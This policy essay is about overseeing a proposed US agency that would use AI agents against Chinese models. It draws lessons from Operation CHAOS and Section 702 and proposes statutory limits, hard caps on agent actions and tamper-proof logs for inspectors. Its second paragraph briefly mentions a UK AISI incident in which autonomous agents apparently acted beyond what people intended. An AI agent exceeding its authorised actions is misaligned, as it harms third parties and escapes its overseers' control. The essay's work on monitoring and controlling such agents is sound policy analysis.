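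Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee is weaker than its American counterparts. The prime minister nominates its members and can keep sensitive material out of its reports, and ministers can refuse to show it some information. It can normally examine only operations that have ended. The committee sent its report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson in October 2019, but he didn't clear it until after that December's election, and it appeared in July 2020.

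Neither body would have prevented UK AISI's incident in July 2026. The institute belongs to the government's technology department, and nobody there had planned to attack real people, so nobody would have asked for a warrant. Because advance approval covers only what people intend to do, an agency that relied on autonomous agents would need a judge's approval for planned hacking, plus live monitoring and inspections for everything its agents did unexpectedly.

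### Could the agency be turned on domestic opponents?

In 1967 President Johnson wanted to know whether foreign powers were behind the protests against the Vietnam War. The CIA started Operation CHAOS to find out, although the law that created the agency barred it from internal security work. The CIA opened files on about 7,200 Americans and built a computer index of some 300,000 names, but found little evidence that foreigners were directing the protests.

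An agency that countered Chinese models could come to monitor Americans in the same way. It might begin by identifying accounts that spread propaganda written by a Chinese model. Some of those accounts would belong to Americans who agreed with the propaganda, and a list of them would look much like a list of the president's critics. AI agents would also make the work easier to hide. About 50 people worked on CHAOS at its height, and any of them could have refused to take part or gone to a newspaper. With enough agents, a handful of loyal officials might do far more than those 50 people did.

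Critics see warning signs in the present administration. EPIC's *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* objects to a Trump directive that lists hostility to traditional views on family, religion and morality alongside support for overthrowing the government. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, alleged a political purge of the FBI in *On Senate Floor, Warner Sounds Alarm on Political Purge of FBI* (2026). More than two dozen groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, told congressional leaders in a November letter that officials had used Section 702 to spy on protesters, journalists and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. They also warned that AI makes it cheaper to analyse Americans' data on a large scale, according to Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?*.

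Supporters of the agency can reply that it would study models, not people. NSPM-11 forbids unlawful surveillance, and the covert-action statute bans operations intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media. A president who wanted to persecute opponents already has the FBI and wouldn't need a new agency. AI agents can also record everything they do, whereas secret services have sometimes avoided leaving records. In 1973 the CIA's director had most of the records of its MKUltra drug experiments destroyed.

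These are fair points, but records protect people only if somebody outside the agency can read them. A ban on "unlawful" surveillance also depends on who interprets the law, and in a secret agency its own lawyer would interpret it first. The FBI could abuse its powers too, but giving similar powers to a second body with fewer people who might object would still carry risk. The danger depends mostly on what the agency can access. A unit that can search Americans' messages would be far more useful against domestic critics than one that tests downloaded models in a sealed network.

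### Remedies

Congress could create the agency by law, so that a new president couldn't rewrite its limits with a memorandum, as happened to NSM-25. CHAOS shows that a prohibition alone isn't enough, so the statute would also need reporting duties and penalties. It could require every approval for AI agents to name the targets, the permitted actions, a maximum number of actions and an end date. The software would have to stop when it reached any of these limits. The law could also treat any step that damages or alters someone else's system as disruption, whatever its purpose, so that inspectors wouldn't have to guess what an agent intended. Some intelligence gathering would then need higher approval than it does now, which would slow it down.

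**Limits on domestic use.** The law could count any result that singles out an American as a search, even if nobody typed a name, and require a warrant for it except in emergencies. The groups that wrote to Congress want a warrant for searches of Section 702 data and a ban on buying Americans' information from data brokers. The House passed a milder bill in April. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* (2026) says the bill would have FBI attorneys approve searches, the DNI's office review them every month, and courts punish people who knowingly break the rules. That would help, but everyone who approved or reviewed a search would still work for the executive branch. The government's strongest objection to warrants is that the FBI often searches for Americans to warn them that foreign hackers have attacked them. An exception for victims who consent would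 deal with many of those cases.

The AI agents' software should send a record of each action to the inspector general as it happens, on a system that neither the agents nor their managers can change. The inspector could then search the whole record without asking the agency's permission. Inspectors would need their own AI tools for this, preferably from a different supplier so that the tools don't share the agents' blind spots. The second copy would give foreign spies another target, but if the agency held the only copy, it could hide its mistakes.

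Overseers need technical staff, because a committee that can't analyse the agency's logs has to accept the agency's summary of them. Ten engineers at $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year, which is small compared with the $84 million that Rosen and Covino want for CAISI. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus that plans to look into the causes of AI failures, according to Lau and colleagues. Because the caucus will rely on members' contacts in government and industry and can't subpoena anyone, the engineers should work for the intelligence committees, the inspectors general and the surveillance court.

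**An expiry date** after, say, four years would require the agency to persuade Congress to renew its powers. Section 702 shows that this gives Congress leverage. The law lapsed in June during a dispute over Trump's choice of acting intelligence chief (CBS News, *Sen. Mark Warner says he hopes Senate can confirm Trump's DNI pick*, 2026). But collection may continue for nine months after the lapse, and in November Clayton told Congress that the amount collected hadn't fallen substantially. Some supporters now hope to add the renewal to the annual defence bill, in which case lawmakers might never get a separate vote on warrants.

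The agency's statute could avoid the first problem by ending existing approvals on the expiry date. Only the powers to search Americans' messages and disrupt other people's computers should lapse. Testing, warnings and software repairs should continue, because an unrelated political quarrel might otherwise stop them suddenly and leave the country exposed.
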